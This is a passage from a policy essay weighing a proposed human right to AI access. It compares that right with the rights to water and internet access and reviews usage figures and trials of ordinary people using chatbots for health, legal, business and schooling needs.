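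Mushkani and colleagues argue that AI has become infrastructure in the way a city's streets are, because it affects the whole of society, is essential to daily life and needs collective management. The right they propose would cover the aims of AI systems, their training data and which risks are acceptable, so it goes beyond the better-known right to have an automated decision explained or to contest it.

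They give four arguments for it. The argument from democratic legitimacy is that decisions affecting the public need the public's participation, and AI now influences loans, university admissions and the political content people see. This is persuasive for a benefits office, which already answers to voters, but less so for private companies. When a supermarket closes its only branch in a village, everyone there is affected, but democracies usually deal with such closures by passing laws, not by giving shoppers a vote in the company.

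Their argument from social justice is that models generalise from large datasets and can miss the values of minorities, so minorities should help design them. Companies could fix some of this by collecting better data, without giving up any control. Simple majority voting could also make things worse for minorities, so the argument supports guaranteed seats for them more than it supports a vote for everyone.

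Another argument is that a few companies could narrow the range of opinion and so weaken epistemic autonomy, which is people's ability to form their own views about what is true or valuable. Covert persuasion seems too weak to do this quickly. It is harder to rule out a gradual narrowing as millions of people get similar answers to questions they had not thought much about.

The last argument is that people produce the data on which AI depends, so they should manage it together. Crowcroft used the same fact to argue for access. The argument for control has a similar gap, since writing things on the internet does not normally give people a say in what others build from them. Mushkani and colleagues fill the gap by holding that communities should own the data collectively, but this will not persuade readers who reject collective ownership.

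To measure how much say people have, they adapt a ladder of citizen participation that Sherry Arnstein drew up in 1969, in which the rungs run from manipulation to citizen control. Their version has four tiers:

- In the consumer-based tier, people use AI services and may fill in a feedback form.
- In the tier that private organisations lead, companies take some account of users' views but keep the decisions.
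- In the government-controlled tier, the state sets binding rules and may consult the public.
- In the citizen-controlled tier, people govern through bodies such as cooperatives that own training data and assemblies that oversee how organisations use AI.

Lehane's "Right to AI" would leave people mostly in the consumer tier, though with more choice between companies. Mushkani and colleagues recommend local AI councils that would begin with advisory roles and might gain authority later. Until then, council members could give advice but would not hold a power in Hohfeld's sense, which requires that their decisions change what others must do.

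The nine projects they review show that participation can work on a small scale. In WeBuildAI, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff designed an algorithm for distributing donations. On past data, it sent more donations than human staff had to poorer areas with less access to food, and participants said they trusted the process more. In another project, volunteers built datasets for machine translation in more than thirty African languages, though outsiders later turned some of that work into commercial products.

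None of the nine projects gave the public control of a general-purpose model. Anthropic's came closest. About a thousand Americans helped write principles for an experimental version of Claude, but the company decided what to do with the result. Mushkani and colleagues observe that many of the projects shared knowledge more than power.

### The case against shared control

According to Mushkani and colleagues, critics of local governance say that citizens' bodies may lack expertise, make conflicting rules and give force to local prejudices. Mushkani and colleagues answer that communities can set the values while specialists handle the technical details, and that local bodies can work alongside central regulation. This division of labour makes sense for some questions, but it is harder to apply to how cautious a chatbot should be about drug doses, because nobody can choose a sensible level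 of caution without knowing how often the model is wrong and what people do when it refuses to answer.

Another difficulty is that companies release new models every few months. An assembly that spent a year recruiting members, briefing them and deliberating could produce rules for a model that is no longer in use. It would do better to settle lasting questions, such as how much notice users deserve before a company withdraws a model, and leave the details of each release to regulators.

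The people who take part may also differ from the people affected. Facebook once let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30 percent of them took part. In December 2012 it held a vote on changes that included ending such votes. By Facebook's count, about 670,000 of its roughly one billion users voted, and nearly nine in ten opposed the changes. Facebook adopted them anyway because turnout was below the threshold. The voters were a tiny, self-selected group, so the company had a reasonable case for disregarding the result, but it had also set the threshold, which required some 300 million people to vote on a policy document.

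Choosing members by lottery and paying them would make an assembly more representative, but it would do little for Maria, who would probably never be a member and would have to live with its decisions. An elected council can also dominate people if the majority is free to treat everyone else as it likes. Pettit's account of democracy therefore relies on people's ability to contest particular decisions as well as on elections. Maria may have more use for a way to challenge the closing of her account than for one vote among millions on how the company should be run.

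### When a seller proposes the right

OpenAI has a plain conflict of interest in its proposal. If governments accepted that everyone has a right to AI, they would have to pay for a great deal of it, and some of the money would probably go to OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* compares the company's 2026 policy paper with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed after OpenAI lobbied him to. The bill provided for outside audits, incident reporting and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. The policy paper also recommends audits, incident reporting and broader access to AI. Tech Policy Press mentions a more sympathetic reading, that OpenAI objected to a single state setting these rules.

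A seller can be right about the value of its product, as vaccine makers usually are about vaccination, but its commercial interest is a reason to check what its proposal leaves out. Lehane's proposal includes a good deal on choice. He wants people to be able to switch easily between AI services and take their data and preferences with them, and he wants common standards so that different companies' tools work together. He also asks lawmakers to require technology companies to let people choose their AI. He complains about "Big Tech platforms" that favour their own products or build their AI into older services, which fits Google and Microsoft better than OpenAI. Still, a general rule on switching would also bind OpenAI.

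He does not mention notice before a company retires a model, reasons for closing an account, or a right of appeal. Requiring these would limit how OpenAI can treat its customers, whereas rules on switching mostly prevent it from making it hard for them to leave.

Easy switching would still reduce dependence. If Maria could move her records and settings to another service in an afternoon, she could leave a company that doubled its price or lowered her usage limit. Frazier's plan for an allowance that she could spend on any certified model would help in the same way. But switching would not bring back a retired model, and the next company's contract might be nearly the same, since almost all the providers that Newman and Sawicki studied reserve the power to change their terms. Switching would help least where companies exclude a whole country, or where a government has made its arrangements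 with a single provider, as Malta has with OpenAI.

### Appeals, open models and public providers

A right to a fair procedure before a cutoff would directly address the father's problem. The United States Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must give people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal. That ruling binds governments, not companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act does require online platforms to give reasons when they suspend a user and to run a complaints system whose decisions are not wholly automated, but how far it covers chatbots is unsettled.

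Such a rule for AI could require a company to explain why it closed an account, have a person review the decision, and let the user download their files during the review. Where someone seems to be using a model to plan an attack, the company could suspend the account first and review the case afterwards. Reviewing millions of cases would cost money, and companies might respond by making accounts harder to open. A rule limited to paying customers and holders of a public guarantee would cost less, but it would exclude free users, who often have the fewest alternatives.

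Open-weight models limit a provider's power more than any appeal could, because nobody can take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. The strongest of them now trail the best closed models by only months, so a guarantee that relied on open-weight models would not have to offer obsolete technology.

Few people will run a strong open-weight model themselves. Most would use it through a hosting company, which could also raise its prices or close accounts. But other hosts could offer the same model, so users could easily leave any one of them, like Pettit's worker who can easily find another job. Open weights would also have helped the users who lost GPT-4o, because someone else could have kept running it.

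Open weights do less to prevent steering, since a downloaded model keeps whatever leanings its maker trained into it, though outsiders can at least examine and retrain it. People would also still depend on makers for new versions. A company that publishes its weights this year can stop next year, and a guarantee of access built on its models would then slowly become outdated.

A public provider could keep AI available. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model, in September 2025. A California law of the same month revived CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, but only set up a group to plan it. A public service could have procedures that private companies avoid, such as published rules, reasons for each closure and an appeal to a court. But it would need steady funding from politicians, who may lose interest.

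The worry about domination applies to governments as well. A ministry that runs the only chatbot most people can afford could read their questions about tax, immigration or the police, and it has stronger political reasons than most companies to slant the answers. Dissidents in an authoritarian state would be safer with a foreign company. Even in a democracy, a public service would protect people best as one option among several. Perhaps the state could pay for an open-weight model at public libraries and universities, and let people spend the same allowance on a commercial service if they preferred. Maria could then leave the public provider as easily as a private one.

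## What the rights to water and internet access show

Neither water nor the internet appears in the two covenants of 1966, the treaties that turned most of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into binding law. Most governments now accept a human right to water, and courts and parliaments in several countries protect internet access to some degree. In both cases lawyers built on rights that states had already accepted. A right to AI would most likely enter the law the same way.

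### How water became a human right

One of the two treaties, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, gives everyone a right to an adequate standard of living, "including adequate food, clothing and housing". The list leaves out water. In November 2002 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the independent experts who monitor the covenant, added it in *General Comment No. 15* (2003). The committee argued that the word "including" makes food, clothing and housing examples, so the right also covers whatever else an adequate standard of living requires, and that water qualifies because people die without it. It also said that the rights to health, food and housing all depend on water, and called water "a prerequisite for the realization of other human rights".

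People can survive without AI, so the committee's main reason for recognizing a right to water does not apply to it. But the committee has also interpreted the covenant to cover less vital things. In 1991 it held that adequate housing includes energy for cooking, heating and lighting, which gives electricity some protection without a separate right to it. AI could be protected in the same way, as part of what a school or clinic owes people.

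A general comment does not bind states as a treaty does. As Reiners explains in *General Comment No. 15 on the Right to Water (2002)*, independent experts monitor each human rights treaty and interpret it in general comments. States can disagree with these interpretations, and some did when Bolivia asked the UN General Assembly to recognise the right in July 2010. The resolution passed by 122 votes to none, with 41 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Recognizing Access to Clean Water, Sanitation* (2010). Just before the vote, Bolivia's delegate changed the word "declare" to "recognize", which implies that the right already existed. The American delegate replied that no such right existed in international law, and the British delegate saw no sufficient legal basis for a freestanding right. Some supporters were also cautious, including Egypt, which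 voted in favour on the understanding that the resolution created no new rights.

Two months later the UN Human Rights Council adopted, without a vote, a resolution that derived the right to water from the right to an adequate standard of living. The United States, which had abstained in July, joined the consensus. Governments were more willing to accept water as part of an existing right than as a new one, and they would probably be at least as wary of a new right to AI.

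### What the right to water requires

The committee divided the right into three components. Availability means enough water, supplied regularly, for drinking, cooking, washing and hygiene. Quality means water free of germs and dangerous chemicals, with an acceptable colour, smell and taste. Accessibility means that people can reach the water safely, can afford it without giving up other rights, face no discrimination, and can get information about it.

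A similar list for AI is easy to draft. A service would be available if it worked on most days and its usage limit was high enough to be useful, adequate in quality if its answers were reliable in the user's own language, and accessible if people could afford it and knew how to use it. Solaiman's three conditions for turning an available model into an accessible one overlap with much of this list.

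The right to water also includes freedom from arbitrary disconnection and an entitlement to a system of supply. Before anyone cuts off a household's water, the authorities must consult the people affected, give reasonable notice and make sure they have a legal remedy and help in using it. If the household has not paid its bill, officials must consider whether it can, and nobody may lose the minimum essential amount of water. These rules also apply when a private company supplies the water. The chatbot terms that Pandit and colleagues examined fall far short of this standard.

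The covenant lets states fulfil the right gradually, which lawyers call progressive realisation, because no poor state can lay pipes to every village in a year. Each state must move towards the full right as quickly as it can, using as much of its available resources as possible, and must justify any deliberate step backwards. Some duties, known as the minimum core, apply at once. They include giving everyone the essential minimum of water, avoiding discrimination, adopting a national plan, and running low-cost programmes for vulnerable groups.

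The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wrote that no state can justify failing to meet its core obligations. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and the committee immediately softened it. A state that lacks the means can defend itself by proving that it used everything it had to meet these obligations first. The core obligations are therefore partly a rule about priorities and the burden of proof. The committee also warned against spending heavily on expensive services that only a privileged few can use. The same criticism would apply to a ministry that bought premium AI accounts for its best universities while rural schools had none.

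### The Mazibuko case

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to "sufficient water", and residents of Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, asked the courts to say how much that was. According to the Constitutional Court's judgment in *Lindiwe Mazibuko and Others v City of Johannesburg and Others* (2009), the city had installed prepaid meters there in a 2004 pilot project to deal with severe water losses and unpaid bills. Each plot received 6,000 litres a month free, and then the meter shut off the supply until somebody bought credit or the next month began.

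The city counted this as 25 litres per person per day, which is correct for a household of eight, but a plot with sixteen residents got half as much per person. The High Court ordered the city to provide 50 litres per person. The Supreme Court of Appeal reduced the figure to 42 and said the city had to supply it free to residents who could not pay, as far as was reasonable given its resources.

The Constitutional Court set aside both rulings and declined to set a quantity of water. Justice Kate O'Regan, writing for a unanimous court, held that the constitution obliges the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to achieve the right to sufficient water progressively, but does not entitle people to sufficient water on demand. O'Regan thought that judges were badly placed to choose a figure and that the right figure would change with circumstances. The court found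 the city's policy reasonable and the meters lawful. According to ESCR-Net's *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others*, the judgment dismayed activists for social and economic rights.

Their disappointment is understandable, because it is hard to judge whether a policy is a reasonable step towards sufficient water without some idea of how much is sufficient. The appeal court had shown that judges could name a quantity and still let the city's duty to supply it depend on the city's resources. But the two lower courts had chosen different numbers, and a figure in a constitutional judgment is hard to revise. A minister had set South Africa's official minimum of 25 litres by regulation. If judges hesitate to set a number for water, they are unlikely to set one for AI tokens, so a legislature or regulator would have to do it.

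The court also held that a prepaid meter only suspends the supply, because the water returns when the customer pays or the month ends. Free chatbots stop and resume in the same way. A court that accepted this reasoning for household water would be unlikely to object when Maria's chatbot cuts her off after five exchanges.

The residents lost the case, but by the time the Constitutional Court heard it, the city had added 4,000 free litres of water a month for households on its register of the poor. The lawsuit may not have caused this change, since the city said it kept its policy under constant review.

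### Whether recognising the right improved supply

At least 39 countries have written a right to water into their constitutions. In an early study, Anand compared six countries that did so in the 1990s with four mostly neighbouring countries that did not, and found no effect on access.

Schiel, Langford and Wilson (2020), in *Does it Matter*, used a much larger sample, covering 123 countries between 2000 and 2015. They measured the share of each population with at least basic drinking water, available within a 30-minute round trip including the queue. Constitutional recognition of the right to water was not associated with better access on its own, but it was when combined with strong democratic governance, including the rule of law and independent courts.

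This makes sense if a right works mainly by giving people something to use in court and in politics. The Phiri campaigners relied on the constitution at rallies as well as in their lawsuit, but it would have been little use to them in a country where judges obey the president. The study cannot prove that the right caused the improvement, since countries that govern well and write such rights into their constitutions may differ in other ways. It also could not detect a change like the one the Phiri residents wanted, because a family with a tap in the yard already counts as having basic water.

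Schiel and colleagues add that much of the right to water already falls under other rights, and that people often rely on the rights to health, housing or education when they sue over water. They cite a study of 157 countries that found lower infant mortality where constitutions contained a right to health, with a large effect in well-governed countries. A state that wanted to use AI to help the sick might achieve more by enforcing an existing right to health than by adding a right to AI.

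### Being cut off from the internet

Courts ruling on internet access have mostly had to decide whether a government may take it away. In 2009 the French parliament passed a law against illegal downloading that let a new agency suspend a household's connection after repeated warnings. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, struck down that power in June. It reasoned that the freedom to communicate ideas, guaranteed by the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, now includes the freedom to get online, so an agency could not impose such a penalty without a judge. Parliament then gave the power to judges, who hardly used it, and the government largely abandoned the penalty in 2013.

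India's Supreme Court considered a much bigger cutoff in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020). The government had shut down the internet in Kashmir in August 2019, when it ended the region's special constitutional status, and a newspaper editor challenged the shutdown. The judges held that the constitution protects speech and trade carried on over the internet. A shutdown therefore has to be proportionate, and officials must publish the order and may not impose it indefinitely. The judges expressly left open whether internet access is itself a fundamental right. They did not end the shutdown themselves, but told officials to review the orders. Fast mobile internet did not return to the whole region until February 2021.

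The UN Human Rights Council resolved in 2012 that people have the same rights online as offline. In 2016 it condemned governments that deliberately disrupt access in violation of human rights law. These resolutions do not bind states or give anyone a claim to a connection.

### Being supplied with the internet

Finland went further by requiring telecom companies chosen by the regulator to offer every permanent home and business a connection of at least one megabit per second at a reasonable price from July 2010. Customers still paid the monthly bill. About 96 percent of the population was already online, and officials thought only around 4,000 homes still needed connecting. The government has since raised the minimum speed to two megabits and then five.

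In *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*, decided in April 2025, the Indian Supreme Court held that digital access is part of the constitutional right to life and liberty. The case concerned survivors of acid attacks and a man with impaired sight who could not pass the online identity checks that banks and phone companies require, because the software asked them to blink or take a photograph of their face. The court told the authorities to make the checks accessible, accept other signs that a live person is present, and keep a paper procedure as an alternative. The ruling gave nobody a free connection, although it is often described as recognising a duty to supply.

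Protection from being cut off from the internet is therefore better established than a duty to supply it. The protection rests on freedom of expression, which nearly every state has accepted, and respecting it costs a government little money. A duty to supply usually depends on legislation under which officials choose which companies must provide a connection and at what speed, as in Finland. Reglitz's philosophical case for free internet access covers both, but the law has mostly adopted only the protection from being cut off.

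The better-established protection has not always had the greater practical effect. It helped to end a penalty in France, but Access Now, a group that campaigns for digital rights, still counted 84 internet shutdowns in India in 2024. Finland's modest guarantee let a small number of remote households demand a connection from a particular company.

AI fits the first kind of protection well. Aswad argues that freedom of expression, the basis of the French and Indian rulings, includes a right to receive AI output. A court could apply that argument to a government that blocked a chatbot. A right to be supplied with AI would need a law like Finland's.

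### The right to benefit from science

The covenant mentions technology more directly in Article 15, which gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, trace this right to the Universal Declaration, which refers to sharing in scientific advancement and its benefits. They also note that poorer states cannot fulfil social rights to the same extent as rich ones, so the right would require different things of Norway and Malawi.

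Governments and lawyers neglected the right to benefit from scientific progress for decades. General Comment No. 25 (2020), by the committee that wrote the comment on water, set out what the right covers. It gave vaccines, fertilisers and technical instruments as examples of benefits, and made it a core duty of states to ensure access to applications of science that are critical to health and other social rights. Applying this test to AI raises the disputed premise of the linkage argument again, that other rights depend on access to it. A clinic's AI system for reading X-rays might qualify where there are no radiologists, but a general chatbot account would qualify only if someone could show such a dependence.

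Access is only one part of the right to science. *A Day Late and a Dollar Short* (Hubert, 2026), a comment on Canada's national AI strategy, divides the right into participating in science, having access to its benefits and being protected from its harms. The strategy's title, *AI for All*, is a promise of access. Hubert argues that governments have treated the public as recipients of AI's benefits and risks while private companies decide what the technology is for. Hubert calls this both a human rights problem and a policy failure.

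Hubert's example is the fight over data centres. Residents have blocked or delayed projects worth billions through zoning decisions and lawsuits, but by the time a town votes on a building, other people have already decided what kind of AI it will run and whom it will serve. Hubert thinks the right to science obliges states to inform people and ask for their views before a consequential technology is in wide use. On this reading, Canada could give every resident an excellent chatbot and still fail to meet its obligation if it had not informed and consulted them first.

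The argument has a stronger legal basis than Mushkani and colleagues' proposal for a new right to govern AI, because Canada has been bound by the covenant since 1976. But Article 15 does not specify how much participation is enough, and a duty to consult before wide deployment would be hard to apply to a chatbot that reaches millions of people within weeks of its release. Hubert also places the duty mainly on states, and the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

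### When a technology becomes a right

In Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Reslan, Malfacini and Chen point out that many necessities began as luxuries and that some became cheap, common and indispensable. They ask whether generative AI is heading for the same point, where people without it are shut out of society and access becomes a right rather than a privilege.

At least two of the three have worked for OpenAI, which would gain if access to AI were recognised as a right. Reslan works in product policy there, according to Lawfare's author profile *Ziad Reslan*. Malfacini's most recent job was also in product policy at OpenAI, according to *Kim Malfacini*, a profile on The Org, a website that collects company organisation charts. Their colleague Lehane had proposed a right to AI fifteen months earlier. These ties are a good reason to test the argument on technologies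 that OpenAI does not sell, though they do not make it wrong.

The internet fits quite well, since the French council cited the spread of online communication and its importance to democratic life when it extended a freedom from 1789 to the internet. Cars fit badly, because governments in much of rural America recognise no right to a car even though it is very hard to hold a job there without one. At most they run a bus service. Being shut out of society gives people a strong claim to a remedy, but the remedy can be either to supply the technology or to keep an alternative open, as the Indian judges did with the paper forms.

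Bank accounts are probably the best precedent for Reslan, Malfacini and Chen. Once European employers, landlords and benefits offices all expected to pay or be paid through a bank, people without an account were in serious difficulty. A 2014 European Union directive gave everyone legally resident there a right to a basic payment account, free or at a reasonable fee. It requires private companies to serve people they might otherwise turn away, though they may refuse if opening the account would break money-laundering rules. But the right came from legislation. Exclusion gave legislators a reason to act, but people without accounts had nobody to sue until the law was passed.

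Reslan, Malfacini and Chen describe a progression from scarcity to plenty, which AI may not follow. Crowcroft and colleagues expect access to AI, which people now take for granted, to become more limited as demand outgrows energy, networks and computing. If they are right, free services could shrink after schools and offices have come to rely on them. Under the law on water, a government would have to justify deliberately reducing access in this way. But that law would not stop an AI company from cutting its free allowance unless the state had already regulated the company.

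### Where AI departs from water and the internet

Water has no substitutes. The internet has some, such as a letter or a visit to an office, and AI has more, though Maria often cannot afford them. If banks and public offices began to deal only with customers' software agents, a government could require them to offer an alternative, much as the Indian court did.

People's need for water is also fairly stable. In the Mazibuko case, the city defended 25 litres and the two lower courts chose 50 and 42, but a person will need about as much in twenty years as today. As websites grew heavier, Finland has twice had to raise its minimum internet speed. With AI, even the unit of measurement is uncertain, because a hundred tokens from a strong model may be worth more than a thousand from a weak one. The UN committee's warning against judging the adequacy of water by volume alone applies even more strongly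 to AI.

Water and internet connections also differ from AI in that they can mostly be supplied without judging what people should think. A laboratory can test whether water is safe without considering anyone's politics, and a connection carries whatever its user looks for, unless someone filters it. A chatbot composes the answer itself, so whoever sets a quality standard for a guaranteed service also has to decide what counts as a good answer to a question about abortion or the ruling party. In this respect AI is more like a public broadcaster or a school curriculum, and democracies usually try to limit ministers' control over the content of both.

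Household water use hardly ever harms other people, but internet use can. France chose to punish the person who broke the law and to let only a judge cut the connection. That approach works less well when a service might help someone cause great damage before a judge hears of it. Solaiman mentions that the man who blew up a Cybertruck in January 2025 had used ChatGPT. A right to AI would need to include exceptions from the start, as the right to a bank account does.

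Changing suppliers is easier with AI than with water. A household usually has a single water pipe, while Maria can open an account with another AI company in a few minutes. But the state that owes the right to water nearly always has authority over the supplier. Johannesburg owned the company that fitted the meters in Phiri, so the residents could sue both in their own courts. Most states have no such authority over OpenAI or Google. The committee on water partly addressed suppliers abroad by asking states to stop their own companies from violating the right in other countries and never to use water as a means of political pressure. Governments have not accepted anything similar for AI. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, openly to hold back a rival.

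## Whether people need AI and whether access helps them

The linkage argument for a right to AI holds only if people can no longer manage without AI, and the capabilities view supports access only where AI makes people more able to live as they choose. Whether these conditions are met is a question of fact. There are good figures on who uses AI, but only a handful of careful trials have tested what it does for its users, and several of those used models that companies have since replaced.

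### What would count as needing AI

For the purposes of a right, someone needs AI if she has no adequate substitute for it, if going without it deprives her of something she is already entitled to, and if she did not choose to go without it. A retired lawyer who refuses on principle to use a chatbot and then loses an appeal against a parking fine doesn't need AI in this sense, because he could have written a good appeal himself and chose not to use the tool. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer and cannot read the notice on her door may well need either AI or a lawyer.

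The clearest case of needing AI would be a requirement to use it, and some employers have one. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was a baseline expectation. That August Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had not started using AI coding tools and had no good reason. Purdue University in Indiana requires undergraduates who began in autumn 2026 to show a working competence with AI before they graduate.

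An employer that requires employees to use AI normally pays for it, though, and a university can do the same for its students. This leaves out people applying from outside, such as a job seeker who has never had a chance to practise. Even so, Shopify doesn't violate anyone's rights by hiring someone else. The right to work would be relevant only if such requirements spread to most of the jobs she could do.

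Courts and public offices use AI in dealing with the public, but they mostly don't require people to use it themselves. The US Social Security Administration, for example, put an AI voice agent on its national phone line in 2025, and callers need only a phone to use it. Some judges have put conditions on using AI, ordering people who file documents to disclose any use of it or to certify that they checked the result.

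The need for AI can also grow without any rule requiring its use. Markovic (2025) warns in *Equal Justice and Generative AI* that poorer Americans' legal needs could grow very fast if the wealthy and powerful use AI against them in disputes where hiring a lawyer is now impractical. For example, a lender that today writes off a $300 debt might sue over it once software can draft the claim for almost nothing. The borrower would then face a lawsuit that no lawyer would take for what she could pay. This would be the strongest kind of case for needing AI, but it is still a forecast.

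### Who uses AI and who is shut out

Microsoft regularly estimates what share of people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, largely from data on its own software. Its estimate for April to June 2026 was 18.8 percent worldwide, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The average was 28.8 percent in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South. Singapore reached 64.3 percent, while the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, ranked twenty-first at 33.0 percent.

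The gap in AI use between North and South is widening slightly. Microsoft (2026) put first-quarter use at 27.5 percent in the North and 15.4 percent in the South, a gap of 12.1 percentage points. Three months later the gap was 12.6 points. However, use grew by a slightly larger percentage in the South.

These figures count against the claim that AI is already indispensable. By Microsoft's count, two in three working-age Americans did not use generative AI in the spring of 2026, although nearly all of them were online and could have used a chatbot for free. Few people go without electricity or a bank account when they can get them free. But the non-users include people AI might have helped, such as a tenant who lost her home and never thought of asking a chatbot. Income seems to matter within countries too. Frazier cites Washington Post reporting that Americans in affluent areas use AI more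 than those in disadvantaged ones.

People in poor countries are much more often shut out against their will. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world, use the internet in 2026, up from a revised 74 percent in 2025, and that 2 billion do not (ITU 2026). Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, reports that 93 percent of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. The rate is 82 percent in towns and 63 percent in the countryside, and 79 percent for men and 74 percent for women.

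Lack of signal accounts for only a small share of the people who are offline. According to the same report, 97 percent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, so only about 250 million are out of range. Roughly 1.75 billion more live within range but are offline. Some of them are babies, and some don't want the internet, but in low-income countries only 57 percent of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) attributes the gap in AI use to a lack of internet connections, basic digital skills and electricity.

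So exclusion that nobody chose is very common, but these people mostly lack electricity, internet connections and computers, rather than AI itself. A right to internet access would already entitle them to the connection, and a chatbot account would be useless to them without one. A right to AI adds most for people who are online but still badly served. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found such a group in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little written text online and fewer people use AI than income and internet access would predict. The report's broader figure, that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, mostly reflects the shortage of electricity, connections and computers.

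The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report in July 2026. The UN General Assembly set up the panel of forty scientists and other experts to assess the technology. It found that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, with the Global South far behind, and warned that "Access alone does not equal benefit." The panel distinguishes access, being able to reach a system, from adoption, building it into how people work and decide. Adoption takes skills, good data and institutions that can act on the answers. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave the same warning in a United Nations press release, saying "AI will not close divides by itself."

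### Trials of ordinary people using AI

The panel's warning fits the best-known experiment on health advice. In 2024 Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of medical problems, written by doctors, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could use one of three chatbots, running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

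Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, which was no better than the comparison group. The models alone chose the right action 56 percent of the time, and people using them did so at most 44 percent of the time. Participants often left out important details, and they did not always pick out the right condition when a model listed it among others. People may describe their own pain more fully than an imaginary illness they read about on a screen, but real patients are also often frightened and in a hurry.

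The panel reports that about one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, so the result matters. The health successes it describes came about differently. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and an existing care network followed up with those who needed treatment. The patients did not use AI themselves but needed a clinic that did. This is evidence for a right to health care that includes good tools, but hardly any evidence for a right to a personal AI account.

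The evidence on people who use AI to represent themselves in court is mostly anecdotal. NBC News reported in 2025 on a tenant in Long Beach, California, who lost her eviction case before a jury, then won on appeal with help from ChatGPT and another AI service. The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of cases in which someone gave a court material that AI had invented. By the end of 2025 it included hundreds of cases, many involving people without lawyers. Neither source shows how often AI helps, because newspapers report surprising wins, and judges notice when AI invents a citation but not when it suggests a sound argument.

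Frazier reports that law professors usually preferred AI answers to those of their colleagues, a finding that resembles the Oxford models' 95 percent result. The professors knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer. Markovic thinks people without lawyers are poorly placed to do either, which exposes them to invented law and misinformation. He proposes training "justice tech workers" to advise them on using AI tools responsibly. He also wants courts to require reasonable checks on facts and legal authorities in the kinds of cases where people often have no lawyer. This would protect a tenant against her landlord's careless use of AI as well as her own.

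A field trial with small businesses gives some reason to doubt that access to AI will reduce inequality. Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser, built on GPT-4, that they could consult over WhatsApp. The researchers did not detect an average effect on sales and profits, but owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15 percent, and those who had been doing badly lost about 8 percent. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they followed different suggestions. The weaker owners tended to act on generic ones, such as cutting prices and advertising more, while the stronger ones found suggestions that suited their business.

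Maria could belong to either group. If she knows her margins, she will ignore a suggestion to sell tacos at a discount. If she doesn't, following the chatbot's advice may put her out of business. A bare right of access would promise only an account like the ones the Kenyan owners received, and those accounts widened the gap between the owners.

Results are better when someone guides the use. In 2024, World Bank researchers tested an after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in which secondary pupils worked on their English with an AI chatbot twice a week for six weeks, with teachers in the room. Pupils randomly offered a place later scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test than the comparison group, enough to lift an average pupil above roughly 62 percent of that group. Because the comparison group had no after-school classes, the study can't separate the effect of the chatbot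 from that of extra hours with a teacher. This matters less to a ministry deciding whether to fund the whole programme than to the question of whether access to AI itself helps.

Some uses of AI need no guidance. A blind man whose app reads his mail aloud benefits as soon as the app works, because he does not have to judge advice. Translating a letter from a school is similar, at least when a small mistake does no harm. For tasks like these, people mainly lack access. When people must choose between an AI's suggestions, the trials support a claim to help with using AI more than a claim to AI itself.

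### Advice that people cannot act on

Better advice would reduce the need for such help. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests the quality of advice for people whose circumstances leave them few options. It uses Sen's capability approach, particularly conversion factors, to measure whether those people could do what the model recommends.

Its 400 scenarios are short messages asking for help, each from an invented person. The researchers wrote them by hand from situations that the UN, Human Rights Watch and similar bodies had documented in more than 80 regions. The messages never state the main obstacle, because people rarely explain what everyone around them knows. For example, an Afghan girl writes about watching her twin brother leave for school each morning, and the model has to work out that her country bars girls over twelve from secondary school.

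An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether the model had understood the situation, whether the person could act on the advice, and how safe it would be to follow. Every model scored lower on advice than on understanding, by 24 percent on average. The average drop was 17 percent for proprietary models and 30 percent for open-weight ones. Six of the models show the range:

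| Model | Understood the situation | Person could act on the advice | Drop | Safety of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 5% | 3.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 13% | 2.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.18 | 3.63 | 13% | 2.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 4.03 | 3.11 | 23% | 3.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 26% | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open-weight) | 2.38 | 1.57 | 34% | 1.95 |

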